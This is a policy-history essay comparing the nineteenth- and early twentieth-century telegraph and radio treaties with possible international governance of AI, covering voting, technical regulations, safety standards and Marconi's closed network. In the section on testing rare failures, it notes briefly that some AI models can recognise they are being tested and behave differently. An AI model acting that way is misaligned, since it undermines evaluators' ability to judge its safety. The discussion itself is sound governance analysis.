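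The radio treaty suited a country with private operators much better. Under Article 1 of the 1906 convention, which Howeth reprints, governments agreed to apply the rules to public ship and coast stations and to make private enterprises obey them too. A government could therefore take part without owning any stations, as long as it had the legal power to decide who could operate one on its coast or under its flag. Article 16 let any other government join on request, with all the duties and advantages of membership.

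The United States also had more to gain from a radio treaty than from a telegraph one. American telegraph companies had for decades made private arrangements with foreign administrations and cable companies. But American ships needed foreign coast stations to answer them, and a contract between two radio companies could not stop a third from interfering with their signals.

Shortly after the First World War, the United States nearly led a merger of the telegraph and radio treaties, as Anthony Rutkowski recounts in a CircleID blog post, *Will Harding's Mistakes in International Telecommunication Cooperation be Repeated?* In August 1919, American, French, British and Italian experts met in Paris to draft new radio rules. President Woodrow Wilson then asked Congress to approve a conference in Washington on every form of electrical communication. Delegates met there in December 1920 and drafted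 a convention for a Universal Electrical Communications Union, which would have combined the two treaties and included a technical committee on radio.

Eleven weeks after Warren Harding became president in March 1921, friends of the new administration questioned Walter Rogers, the State Department official behind the plan, for two days at a New York hotel. According to Rutkowski, they made clear that the work would stop. The evidence is a 311-page transcript, marked confidential, that Rogers left in the American archives.

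Rutkowski blames Harding almost entirely, in a post that is openly a warning about Donald Trump. Rogers's own explanation, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1922, was an older obstacle. He wrote that unless the United States changed its policy, it could not take part in arrangements for "the joint regulation of rates of services provided by commercial enterprises". That obstacle had kept the country out of the telegraph union under presidents of both parties, and Wilson's draft would have faced it even if Harding had lost the election.

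The 1932 merger avoided this problem by letting a government join the new union if it accepted the general convention and at least one set of regulations. The United States accepted the radio regulations but not the telegraph and telephone regulations.

### How colonies came to have votes

If each administration is a member, an empire with several administrations has several votes. The St Petersburg telegraph convention of 1875 explicitly allowed this. Each administration had one vote, and administrations under the same government could vote separately if that government asked the host country through diplomatic channels before the conference opened and each administration sent its own delegation.

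Britain gained most from this rule, which gave each telegraph administration one vote regardless of the length of its lines. A state could therefore gain votes by splitting its telegraph department. The Australian colonies and New Zealand began to join in 1878, followed by Ceylon and others, and the British empire's total reportedly reached thirteen votes. Russia complained, since it ran the telegraphs of an empire stretching from Poland to the Pacific but had only one vote because it had organised them as a single administration.

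The 1906 radio convention borrowed ten articles from the St Petersburg treaty, but not the one on voting. Its Article 12 gave each country one vote and allowed a later conference to count a colony, possession or protectorate as a country for voting. No government could have more than six votes in total, including its own.

A protocol signed with the convention set out how a colony could get its vote:

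1. The ruling government had to declare that the colony was joining. Its own adherence did not cover its colonies, and it could bring them in together or one at a time.
2. It had to apply to the International Bureau for the colony's vote at least six months before the next conference.
3. The other governments were told of the application and had two months to make similar ones.
4. The conference settled the number of votes at the start of its deliberations, so that any colony it admitted could vote throughout.

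The third step let rivals match any increase in a country's votes. If Britain applied for a vote for Canada, Germany could respond by applying for a vote for one of its African colonies.

The list of signatures shows that governments still did not apply a strict test of statehood in 1906. Austria and Hungary signed as two countries, although they shared an emperor and a foreign minister. Bulgaria was still formally subject to the Turkish sultan, but it signed alongside Turkey.

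At London in 1912, governments wrote the colonial votes into the convention itself. The list of territories counted as countries included British India, Canada and Tunis, but also Alaska, the Panama Canal Zone and Western Siberia. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and the United States each had enough entries to reach the maximum of six votes. If only these five of the 27 governments that signed in 1906 had gained extra votes, they would have held 30 of the 52 votes.

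By then, a vote had little to do with running a separate network. The great powers had agreed on equal shares of votes for themselves and then found territories to attach them to, such as Western Siberia, which nobody supposed had its own communications policy. The votes belonged to sovereign governments, as Article 12's phrase "at the disposal of one Government" already implied. The cap and the list applied only to radio conferences, and the telegraph union kept its older rule until 1932.

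### Was this a different kind of international order?

The historian Douglas Howland argues in *An Alternative Mode of International Order* (2015) that the nineteenth-century telegraph and postal unions formed a parallel system to the society of European states. In the usual account, those states treated each other as sovereign equals and admitted outsiders only when they judged them civilised enough. A member of the unions was an administration with a service to run, and it had the same formal rights whether or not European lawyers regarded its country as fully sovereign.

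Japan and Siam are good evidence for this view. Both joined the telegraph union decades before their unequal treaties with Western powers ended. Bulgaria could also take part in its own name while diplomats still treated it as part of the Ottoman Empire.

The colonies are much weaker evidence. British officials ran India's telegraphs, and Indians had no say in who represented India in Vienna. France controlled Tunis's foreign relations. Egypt was a largely self-governing province when it joined, and it remained a member after British troops occupied it six years later. A separate vote for a colony usually gave its rulers an extra vote without giving its people any say. Russia's complaint makes sense only if the other members expected the British delegations to vote together.

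A colonial administration did have some interests of its own, such as protecting its revenue, and a charge that suited London might not suit Calcutta. But officials who answered to London could pursue such a disagreement only so far. Howland is therefore right that the formal test was different, and the difference benefited independent countries outside Europe. Among the colonies, however, it mostly reproduced the existing distribution of power with more members. This fits Krasner's argument that power determines which of several workable rules states adopt, and the list of 1912 fits it even better.

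Users had no vote, and the merchants and newspapers that paid for most telegrams took no part in the decisions. Some private companies could attend but not vote.

### Who would qualify for an AI union?

The telegraph union admitted only governments that operated their own telegraphs, so in 1865 it excluded Britain, where companies ran them. An AI body that applied the same test literally would exclude the United States, because companies train and run the most capable models.

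The 1906 radio convention offers a more useful test. A government would qualify for membership if it had legal authority over a frontier developer and could make it follow the rules. That would include the United States, China and perhaps a few others, depending on how the members defined "frontier". They would have to revise that definition as more countries caught up, or let any government join on request, as Article 16 of the convention did.

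An agreement to limit training would need to include the countries that host data centres as well as those with authority over developers, because a company can train a model abroad. Host countries matter much less for an agreement on test methods. A host country can inspect a data centre or cut off its electricity, even if it has no developers of its own. Its position is much like that of Persia, which mattered to the telegraph network because of the line that crossed it.

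A third approach is to admit companies as members. The legal scholar Judit Bayer proposes this in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025). Bayer argues that the largest technology companies have "functional sovereignty" because they control infrastructure, computing power and data that governments depend on. Bayer compares them to medieval lords who owed military service to a king. The proposed Global AI Treaty Organisation would include states, major companies, safety researchers and civil society groups. Governments would have a formal role in its decisions and a veto over its basic ethical standards. To make agreement easier, it would begin with the narrow aim of preventing a global catastrophe caused by AI, and leave human rights and other contested values out of the treaty.

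Bayer gives two main reasons for including companies. First, industry bodies often agree on technical standards while hostile governments are still arguing. Second, companies already lobby governments heavily, and a formal seat would make some of that lobbying public.

The history of colonial voting suggests that company votes could give some governments extra influence. Suppose an organisation gave one vote each to 30 governments and ten developers, six of them American and four Chinese. If both governments could tell their companies how to vote, the United States would have seven of the 40 votes and China five, while every other country had one. Other members would soon make Russia's complaint. They could copy the 1906 remedy and cap the combined votes of each government and the companies under its authority, but then a company's vote would depend on how many other member companies came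 from the same country. Companies are also harder to direct than colonial officials, and if they voted independently, they would help write the limits on their own products.

Bayer sees some of this as an advantage, since it would recognise the greater weight of the leading AI powers while keeping states formally equal. But the companies could provide expertise and accept obligations without voting, so Bayer's case for involving them is stronger than the case for giving them votes.

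Company membership would also need a size threshold. China alone had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but only a few of them train models near the frontier.

### A few powers or every state

The number of members an agreement needs depends on its task. For a common format or a shared network, more members are generally better. The 20 members in 1865 formed 190 pairs that could exchange messages under one set of rules, while ITU's present 194 members form 18,721.

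The more states that could break a limit on dangerous training, the less likely it is to hold. If each capable state has a 95 per cent chance of holding back for a year, independently of the others, the chance that two such states both do so is about 90 per cent, and the chance that ten all do so is about 60 per cent. Leaving eight of the ten out of the treaty would make it easier to negotiate, but it would not make those eight any less likely to carry out dangerous training. Adding a hundred states that have no means of doing such training would barely change the chance that the limit holds, although some of them might supply chips or host data centres, and all of them could suffer from an accident.

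Governments have built both large and small forums, and none of them limits what a developer may train. The broadest is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Governments, companies and civil society groups took part in its first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The earlier AI summits were more selective. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar write that rich countries and technology companies dominated the meetings at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Most of those who attended the Paris summit in 2025 were still American or European, and only the Indian summit of February 2026 drew a more representative group.

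The choice of chairs reflects the formal equality of states. El Salvador and Estonia led the first Dialogue. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 under South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. The new chairs must seek "common understandings on priority areas" before a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. Even this modest goal may be hard to reach. The first chairs reported that governments disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

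Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue's main strength is that it includes everyone, which gives it legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Agreement was easier in the early telegraph union. Its members had equal votes and very unequal power, but they all had a network and wanted to connect it. Most UN members have no frontier developer, and they often want an AI agreement to give them access to the technology.

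The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members are experts rather than delegates. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says that forty of them prepared the panel's first report in three months and presented it in Geneva. The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. Like the Berne Bureau, it has no power over governments, but it forms its own judgements, which the bureau did not do.

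China has founded a separate intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, but not the United States (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). By November, China's legislature had ratified the agreement and the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members (Mchunu, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

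WAICO welcomes new members, as the telegraph union did, and its aims are broad. The founding agreement calls for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But the ministry's stated focus is on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries, and Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years. These are good reasons for a country without a frontier developer to join, but they do little to attract the other leading AI power, so for now WAICO is better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it.

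The two leading powers, the United States and China, have begun to talk to each other separately. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the regular dialogue one on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing used "AI".

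The United States and China planned their next AI talks for November. While the talks were still pending, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. Voting is not an issue in a forum with only two members, and these two governments have authority over many of the developers that a limit on training would have to cover. But if they agree on such a limit, they will also need the cooperation of the other countries where those developers use data centres, which are not part of the talks.

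## How technical rules were set and revised

Members of the telegraph union mostly used their votes to change operating rules. These rules were in the regulations, so members could update them for better equipment and growing traffic without renegotiating the convention.

### A convention and its regulations

By 1855 the Austro-German union had amended its founding treaty three times, which left its rules scattered over four conventions. Its members reorganized them at Stuttgart in 1857. According to *L'Union télégraphique internationale (1865-1915)* (1915), the history by the Bureau international de l'Union télégraphique in Berne, the new convention contained only what the members regarded as fixed: the legal relations between the states, the foundations of the union and the tariffs. They put everything they expected to change into two annexes: regulations for the union's dealings with the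 public, and a service instruction for staff on how to operate the lines. The administrations could amend both annexes by agreement among themselves.

ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015) calls this a landmark decision and traces the two-part form to it. That slightly oversimplifies the history, since the German states had already attached regulations and a service instruction to their treaty in 1853. In 1857 they added a principle for sorting the rules and let officials revise the technical ones.

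In 1865 the telegraph union adopted the existing practice of dividing rules between a convention and regulations, but it did not sort them very carefully. At the Rome conference of 1871–72, members asked the Berne Bureau to redraft both texts, putting everything permanent in the convention and every detail subject to revision in the regulations, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Rome, 1871-1872)*. The convention they signed at St Petersburg in 1875 had only 21 articles. Its main promises, such as everyone's right to send a telegram and the duty to keep telegrams secret, did not depend on the instrument used, so members could bring in the telephone without changing the convention.

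The regulations were easier to change than the convention but just as binding. Article 11 of the 1906 radio convention gave its regulations "the same force" as the convention itself, so governments had to follow the rules on matters such as wavelengths and calling procedures even though those rules appeared in an annex.

### Conferences, majorities and the formal refusal

The meetings of officials that followed the St Petersburg conference were called administrative conferences because the delegates represented their telegraph administrations. At these meetings, experts from bodies such as the British Post Office updated the operating rules and the table of rates.

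Six of these conferences met between 1879 and 1908, an average of one every five and a half years counting from St Petersburg. The First World War then interrupted them, and the members did not revise the regulations again until 1925. In the meantime, each government controlled international telegraphy as it pleased.

In 1861 the German union decided that tariffs, treaties with foreign states and a few other important matters required unanimity, while an absolute majority could settle the rest. Accounts of the telegraph union's voting rules conflict. Some say it required unanimity until 1908. But ITU's booklet on the Paris conference reports that the delegates of 1865 agreed to decide by simple majority, and ITU's centenary history of 1965 describes simple majority voting as a principle throughout the union's existence.

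The conflict may be partly about the effect of a vote, since a majority could adopt a new rule but could not force every administration to apply it. A member that lost the vote could formally refuse to be bound by the decision. The text of the 1906 radio convention went further towards unanimity, since Article 11 let governments modify the convention and regulations "by common consent".

If a majority voted to accept telegrams written in a new kind of commercial code, an administration could refuse the change and keep applying the old rule at its own offices. The others could use the new rule among themselves, but their clerks would have to remember the exception for telegrams to the country that had refused.

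ITU's centenary history notes that members rarely used this right to refuse, probably because most of the rules dealt with coordination problems, where a refusal mainly hurts whoever makes it. The right may also have made majority voting more acceptable, because no delegate had to fear that losing a vote would force an expensive change at home.

A refusal would do much more damage to an agreement on restraint than to one on technical rules. If one frontier developer's government refused a limit on dangerous AI training, the others would have good reason to refuse too. An AI agreement could safely let parties formally refuse reporting formats or communication protocols, but not the limits that each party accepts only because its rivals do.

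### What the Berne Bureau did

France wanted a stronger institution than the one the union eventually got. In 1865 it proposed a permanent commission, with one delegate from each member, to draw up maps of the network, collect statistics and study technical questions. The other delegates rejected the commission and asked the French administration to make only the map. Three years later, the Swiss administration suggested a permanent bureau for administrative work, and the members agreed.

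The Swiss government appointed the director and staff and advanced the money. The office started with three employees. It published the union's service documents and statistics, prepared its conferences and, from 1869, produced a monthly journal on developments in telegraphy. It also sent out notices of broken lines. When the connection between Nagasaki and Shimonoseki failed, for example, the office told the other administrations that telegrams were going by ship several times a week.

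Members chose how much to pay for this. Each picked one of six classes, worth 25, 20, 15, 10, 5 or 3 units, and the cost of a unit depended on the year's expenses:

contribution = units chosen × total expenses ÷ total units chosen by all members

In 1910 the expenses came to 126,000 gold francs and the members had chosen 630 units in total, so each unit cost 200 francs. A member in the top class paid 5,000 francs and one in the bottom class paid 600. Paying more did not give a member more votes. ITU still uses a version of this system.

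Under the radio convention of 1906, the bureau also examined requests for changes to the treaty, published the amendments that governments adopted, and kept a list of radio stations with their locations, wavelengths, opening hours and charges. Administrations sent in corrections during the first ten days of each month. The bureau's radio section opened on 1 May 1907, according to ITU (2024), more than a year before the treaty took effect.

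The bureau also had to make sure that each station's three-letter call sign was unique. This duty went beyond circulating information and gave the bureau a small part in running the system, but it still could not tell a government whether to license a station or which wavelength to give it.

### Rules for connecting

The technical rules fall into three groups: rules for connecting equipment, dividing the money and sharing the airwaves. Members had different reasons to obey each group of rules, and technical progress affected each group differently.

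Interface rules let equipment and operators work together. The best-known example is the choice of Morse apparatus in 1865, which the delegates described as provisional. Calling it provisional was wise, because better machines already existed. David Hughes had patented a telegraph in 1855 with a piano-style keyboard and, at the receiving end, a rotating wheel that printed each letter on paper, so nobody had to decode dots and dashes. Early versions sent 40 to 45 words a minute, compared with about 25 for Morse. Émile Baudot's system of 1874 encoded each letter as five electrical impulses and carried several messages over one wire by giving each a share of the time.

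In the regulations of 1903, the union's members matched equipment to traffic instead of replacing one compulsory machine with another. They kept Morse for lines with moderate traffic, recommended Hughes apparatus for busier ones, and advised administrations to use Baudot's system or something similar on lines that carried more than 500 telegrams a day. A small office could keep its cheap equipment while the main routes became faster. Overall, the union rarely recommended particular machines, partly because members thought strict control might hold back scientific progress.

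Governments took the same approach to radio. The 1906 regulations left stations free to choose their apparatus but required them to keep up with technical progress as far as possible. The regulations did fix how stations communicated with each other. A ship's operator first had to listen for other traffic and wait for a pause. The operator then called on the coast station's normal wavelength, giving that station's call letters three times, the word "de" (French for "from") and the ship's own call letters three times. If three calls, two minutes apart, brought no answer, the ship had to wait half an hour before trying again.

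The distress signal SOS was also an interface rule, since it was useful only if operators everywhere recognised it. But the regulations burdened stations by requiring any that heard the signal to stop their own traffic until the exchange about the emergency was over.

### Rules for charging

At telegraph conferences, members spent more time on rates than on any other subject, because each franc a sender saved came out of some administration's income.

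At the Berlin conference of 1885, Carsten Tank Nielsen, who ran Norway's telegraphs, described how administrations had earlier kept domestic telegrams cheap and tried to balance their budgets by charging as much as they could for international and transit traffic. This was intolerable for a country at the edge of Europe, because almost all its foreign telegrams had to cross several other countries.

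The uniform national rates of 1865 made the price of a telegram easier to calculate. Under the older zone system, the price depended on the distance between the two offices, which clerks measured on special maps. With uniform rates, they only had to add up one figure for each country on the route.

For radio, governments capped prices instead of fixing them. A coast station could charge up to 60 centimes a word and a ship up to 40, so the radio part of a ten-word message cost at most 10 francs. Senders also paid for the telegraph line on land. A government could approve higher rates for stations that had a range of more than 800 kilometres or were exceptionally difficult to run.

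The Stuttgart delegates of 1857 put the basis of the tariffs in the convention, and after 1875 the union let officials at administrative conferences set the table of rates. That made rates easier to revise, but they remained almost as controversial. Later conferences had to deal with devalued currencies, the cost of buying out private companies, and competition from the telephone and radio.

### Rules for sharing the airwaves

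Rules of use divided up the radio wavelengths, on which one station could interfere with others. In 1906, for example, wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres were chosen for public traffic. A government could still allow coast stations to use other wavelengths for long-range or special services, provided that they were either no longer than 600 metres or longer than 1,600 metres.

The 1906 regulations also limited a ship's transmitting power to one kilowatt in normal conditions. An operator could exceed that limit when the nearest coast station was more than 300 kilometres away or when obstacles blocked the signal. All stations had to use the least energy needed for reliable communication, a restraint that choosing a call sign did not require.

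The first radio regulations were 15 pages long, according to ITU. They could be short because they mainly covered ships and the coast stations that served them. By 1927 two public wavelengths were no longer enough. More services were competing for the same spectrum, so governments had to specify who could use each part of it. They adopted the Washington frequency table and set up a system for reporting the frequencies their stations used.

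### New systems that could not talk to old ones

Taken literally, the duty of intercommunication in Article 3 of the 1906 convention could have banned any invention that did not work with existing sets. Governments dealt with this problem in Article IV of the Final Protocol, a list of further terms that they signed the same day and gave the same force as the convention.

It permitted a system that could not communicate with others if the incapacity came from "the specific nature of such system" and not from devices adopted "for the sole purpose of preventing intercommunication". The stated aim was to avoid impeding scientific progress.

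The change from sparks to continuous waves could create a genuine technical incompatibility. A simple receiver turned a series of sparks into a buzz that the operator could hear as dots and dashes. A steady wave made no such sound in it, so a ship with an old receiver might not be able to read a station that used only continuous waves. Scrambling ordinary Morse signals just to shut out a competitor's customers would not count as a genuine incompatibility.

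The word "sole" weakened the rule considerably, because a company could defend almost any barrier by pointing to a second purpose, such as keeping messages private or making better use of the equipment. The protocol also set no time limit, so a system that began as an honest experiment could remain incompatible for years, even after engineers had found an affordable way to connect it.

Rules for AI agents could run into the same difficulty. Most agents exchange text or structured data, which agents built on another company's model can also read. Two copies of one model might communicate faster by passing each other the numbers that represent their internal state, but a different model usually could not interpret them. Under the 1906 test, a developer could use this method because the incompatibility results from how it works, but could not alter an ordinary message format merely to keep competitors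 out.

An updated version could drop the word "sole" and require developers to publish a way of connecting within a fixed period. A government might still have reason to restrict exchanges of internal numbers for safety, even if every company's agents could take part, because people cannot easily read them.

### Recommendations instead of rules

The first two consultative committees, one for long-distance telephony and one for the telegraph, date from the Paris conference of 1925, according to ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Paris, 1925)*. The telephone committee grew out of a body of experts that had begun work the year before. Governments added a radio committee in Washington in 1927, and it held its first full meeting in The Hague in September 1929.

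The telephone needed the most attention because every section of an international line had to meet a suitable standard. A clerk could copy out a faint telegram and send it on at full strength, but nobody could do that with a conversation. The telephone committee therefore met each year and had its own secretariat and laboratory in Paris. The telegraph committee met only every other year and saw no need for a secretariat or laboratory.

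Any member of the union could join a committee, and those that took part shared the costs. Study groups examined specific problems, and the Berne Bureau published their conclusions as recommendations. An administration could ignore a recommendation without breaking a treaty, but it usually had a practical reason to follow it, because equipment that met the common specification was easier to connect.

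In 1857, the German states had moved technical detail from the convention to regulations that officials could revise. The committees went further by letting engineers deal with some of that detail without adopting a binding rule. ITU's members later asked the joint telegraph and telephone committee whether its recommendations could replace the vast majority of the remaining treaty rules, with an answer due at a conference in 1973, as ITU's *Administrative Telegraph and Telephone Conference (Geneva, 1958)* records.

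Recommendations work well when people already want to follow a rule, but they are a poor way to limit a transmitter's power or keep broadcasters out of a band reserved for ships. When governments merged their treaties in 1932, they kept binding regulations for radio, the telegraph and the telephone.

### Protocols for AI agents

Companies have written the main protocols for AI agents without a treaty. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI programs to outside tools and data. In April 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent, which lets agents list their abilities for other agents and accept tasks from them. During 2025 both companies transferred their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

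AI protocols such as the Model Context Protocol are interface rules much like the ones for telegraph lines, but companies revise them far more quickly. The Model Context Protocol went through four dated versions between November 2024 and November 2025. Under these, two programs start a session by comparing the versions they support. They use one they share, or disconnect if there is none. A developer can therefore keep an older version for a while, much as a telegraph administration could by formally refusing a revision, but will lose connections as others stop supporting it.

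Governments have little reason to take over this work while companies benefit from compatibility, but they may have more to contribute where a protocol affects people who are not using it. Companies can agree among themselves on the format an agent uses to book a flight. If the agent commits fraud, however, somebody has to be able to find out who was responsible for the agent. A company might save money or attract customers by making its agents hard to trace, so voluntary adoption of a rule on identifying agents would not be enough.

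The telegraph union's price rules have no close equivalent in AI so far. A company that sends requests to another company's model normally pays the advertised price under a contract, and governments do not have to divide the revenue among themselves.

### ISO, Europe and ITU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee. National standards bodies vote on the drafts. A draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. No country has to adopt the standard unless its own law requires it.

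The joint committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It requires organisations to assign responsibilities for managing AI, assess risks, keep records and correct problems, all of which an auditor can check. But it does not specify how often a model may give dangerous advice or which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, so a well-managed company could meet the standard and still build a hazardous system.

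The European Union has tied standards more closely to law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method meets the requirement.

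The EU's AI Act leaves technical detail to standards bodies, much as the old telegraph conventions left it to separate regulations. But telegraph officials usually knew what a technical rule had to achieve before they wrote it. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the standards bodies have to work out what that means for very different products. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Separating law from technical detail does not save much time if companies cannot apply the law until the detail exists.

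The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the Commission can change that figure without a new law. An international agreement could make its threshold similarly easy to change by stating the duty in its convention and putting the number in its regulations. The threshold would still decide which companies had to comply, so governments would probably argue about it as much as telegraph administrations argued about rates.

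ITU's work on AI has stayed fairly close to its traditional subject, telecommunications. A 2019 recommendation, for instance, describes how operators can build machine learning into their telecommunications networks. ITU has also organised the AI for Good summits since 2017 and runs a database of AI standards with ISO and IEC. Its members adopted their first general resolution on AI at Bucharest in 2022 and framed it around telecommunications and related technologies.

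ITU has long experience of getting governments and companies to agree on recommendations, which gives it a natural role in matters such as network management or methods for marking AI-generated video. But its engineers have no particular authority on limiting the training of frontier models, and its procedures provide no means of inspection.

### Writing a standard for safety

A telegraph clerk could test an interface rule by sending a message, and an inspector can measure a transmitter's wavelength with an instrument. There is no comparable measurement for the safety of an AI model. Even for a narrow question, such as whether a model can help someone break into a network, the answer depends on the tools, time and instructions the tester gives the model.

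Government AI institutes have tried to make their tests more consistent. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Some members ran the same tests on an open-weights model from Meta, and in 2025 they jointly tested agents. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could affect the result. New measurements often have this problem, but it means that a pass may partly reflect how the institute ran the test.

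Rare failures cause a further problem. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. A model that failed once in a million requests would still fail about 1,000 times a day if it answered a billion requests daily. These figures hold only if the tests resemble ordinary use, and some AI models, unlike spark transmitters, can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

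Article 8 of the 1906 radio convention told stations to avoid disturbing one another "as far as possible", which is no more precise than the European requirement that AI systems be appropriately robust. The delegates could not yet put a number on acceptable interference, but they required things that an official could check and that would probably reduce it, including tuned equipment on ships, a limit on power and a certificate for each operator. To earn the certificate, an operator had to receive at least 20 words a minute and know the regulations. Later conferences replaced or tightened the technical rules as equipment improved.

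Governments could treat AI the same way. They could require developers to run specified tests, give outside evaluators enough time and access, keep records of failures and protect model weights to a stated level. Inspectors could verify whether a developer had met these requirements, although meeting them would not prove that a model was safe. The results would also help governments find out which precautions work.

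This is a good argument for starting before the science is settled, although relying on later revisions is riskier with AI than it was with radio. Radio operators heard interference immediately, so each conference had years of experience to draw on, and a poor rule did limited damage in the meantime. A dangerous ability in an AI model may go unnoticed until somebody uses it, and a serious accident could happen before anyone can revise the standard.

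The telegraph union could wait five years for its next conference because an outdated apparatus rule mostly meant slower telegrams. An outdated AI safety standard could miss a serious danger, so the standard should state how long its tests remain valid and require new ones when a developer substantially changes a model or gives it new tools. Governments would also need the power to stop a release when evaluators found a danger that the standard had missed.

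## What the agreements required of private companies

A technical rule affects a private company only if a government enforces it or ignoring it would lose the company business. Both pressures worked on the firms that laid submarine cables. Guglielmo Marconi's radio company was harder to deal with, because for some years it gained business by refusing to connect with its competitors.

### Cable companies outside the union

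Private companies owned most of the long undersea cables. They could not be members of the telegraph union because they were not administrations, but from the early 1870s they could send non-voting representatives to its conferences.

Private cable companies followed the telegraph union's rules because they had to exchange traffic with government networks. A telegram from London to Bombay might cross the sea on a company's cable, but it began and ended on government land lines. A company that counted words differently or kept its accounts in another form would have had trouble handing over its telegrams.

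Governments could also refuse to let a cable come ashore. John Lamb of the British Post Office told the Berlin conference of 1903 that his government's monopoly ended at the limit of its territorial waters, but that cable companies needed permission to land their cables. In return, Britain made them accept messages from everybody. According to ITU's translation of the minutes, the French delegate, Bordelongue, said that the companies now followed the union's regulations. He added that the Post Office was only waiting for some older concessions to expire before it made the remaining companies adhere formally. The translator, George Neilson, worked for a cable operator, the Eastern Telegraph Company.

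Radio stations had no cables to bring ashore. Under British law in 1903, a company could build a station on the coast, communicate with ships outside territorial waters and decide whose messages to accept.

### How Marconi's company made money

Most makers of radio equipment sold it at a fixed price, but Marconi's company, founded in 1897, wanted a continuing income. Waterbury (1903), an American delegate at Berlin, reported in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* that the company would sell a set only with a fourteen-year royalty, charged either separately or as part of a higher price. On merchant ships, the company usually leased out the equipment and supplied the operator. It also ran its own coast stations. At the time, the De Forest company in the United States was the only other firm that both made equipment and ran a network.

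Except in emergencies, Marconi operators did not exchange messages with stations that used a competitor's equipment. If a shipping route passed ten coast stations and Marconi's company controlled eight, a ship with another maker's set could exchange routine messages with only two, even if its signals reached all ten. Shipowners therefore had a good reason to choose Marconi, whether or not its set was better or cheaper, and each ship that did so made the network more attractive to other owners.

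Lloyd's, the London insurance market, strengthened this position through its signal stations around the world, which reported ship movements. Sydow, the German official who presided over the 1903 conference, said that Lloyd's had promised to use only Marconi equipment in its stations and not to communicate with ships that used other systems. Its stations had already ignored calls from such ships.

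In the best-known refusal, in 1902, a Marconi coast station would not take a message from the liner *Deutschland*, which carried German equipment. Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, was aboard, returning from the United States. Sources disagree about where this happened. Waterbury writes that the station on the Isle of Wight answered at first and stopped when its operators discovered the rival equipment. Other accounts place the refusal off Nantucket, Massachusetts, where the prince was trying to thank President Theodore Roosevelt for his hospitality. Waterbury says the emperor called a conference because of the incident. The historian Kirsten Lykkebo, in *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, treats it more cautiously, as a story other historians often repeat.

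Some refusals had serious consequences. Admiral Henry Manney, an American delegate in 1906, reported that a steamer with Marconi equipment had withheld information from a US government vessel searching for an abandoned ship that could sink others. In another case, he wrote, a Marconi station deliberately interfered when a government vessel that had suffered losses in a storm tried to send word through a merchant ship. Howeth quotes both accounts, but Manney was campaigning against the company's policy and had a reason to choose the worst examples.

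### The case against monopoly in 1903

Under the German proposal for the Berlin conference, governments would grant coast station concessions only to operators who agreed to exchange messages with stations using other systems. Sydow argued that a closed network made radio less useful to shipping. He also argued that competition would improve the technology, in which no system had yet proved superior.

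Germany also had a commercial interest. Its main radio firms had just combined to form Telefunken, which the state openly supported. But delegates from countries without a state-backed radio firm made much the same argument. Bordelongue said governments should regulate the public service and leave the sale of instruments to the companies. He found it odd that a business would turn away paying customers, and suspected that Marconi's company was trying to impose its own equipment on everyone.

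Commander Cardarelli, an Italian delegate, wanted the duty to cover only systems that an international commission judged to have enough range, organisation and reliability, and suggested a range of 300 to 400 kilometres as an example. His fellow delegate Solari wanted governments to adopt a single system temporarily. Solari said he had no fixed preference, but added that he had received more than 2,000 words from 4,000 kilometres away with Marconi's apparatus and doubted that other systems could match this.

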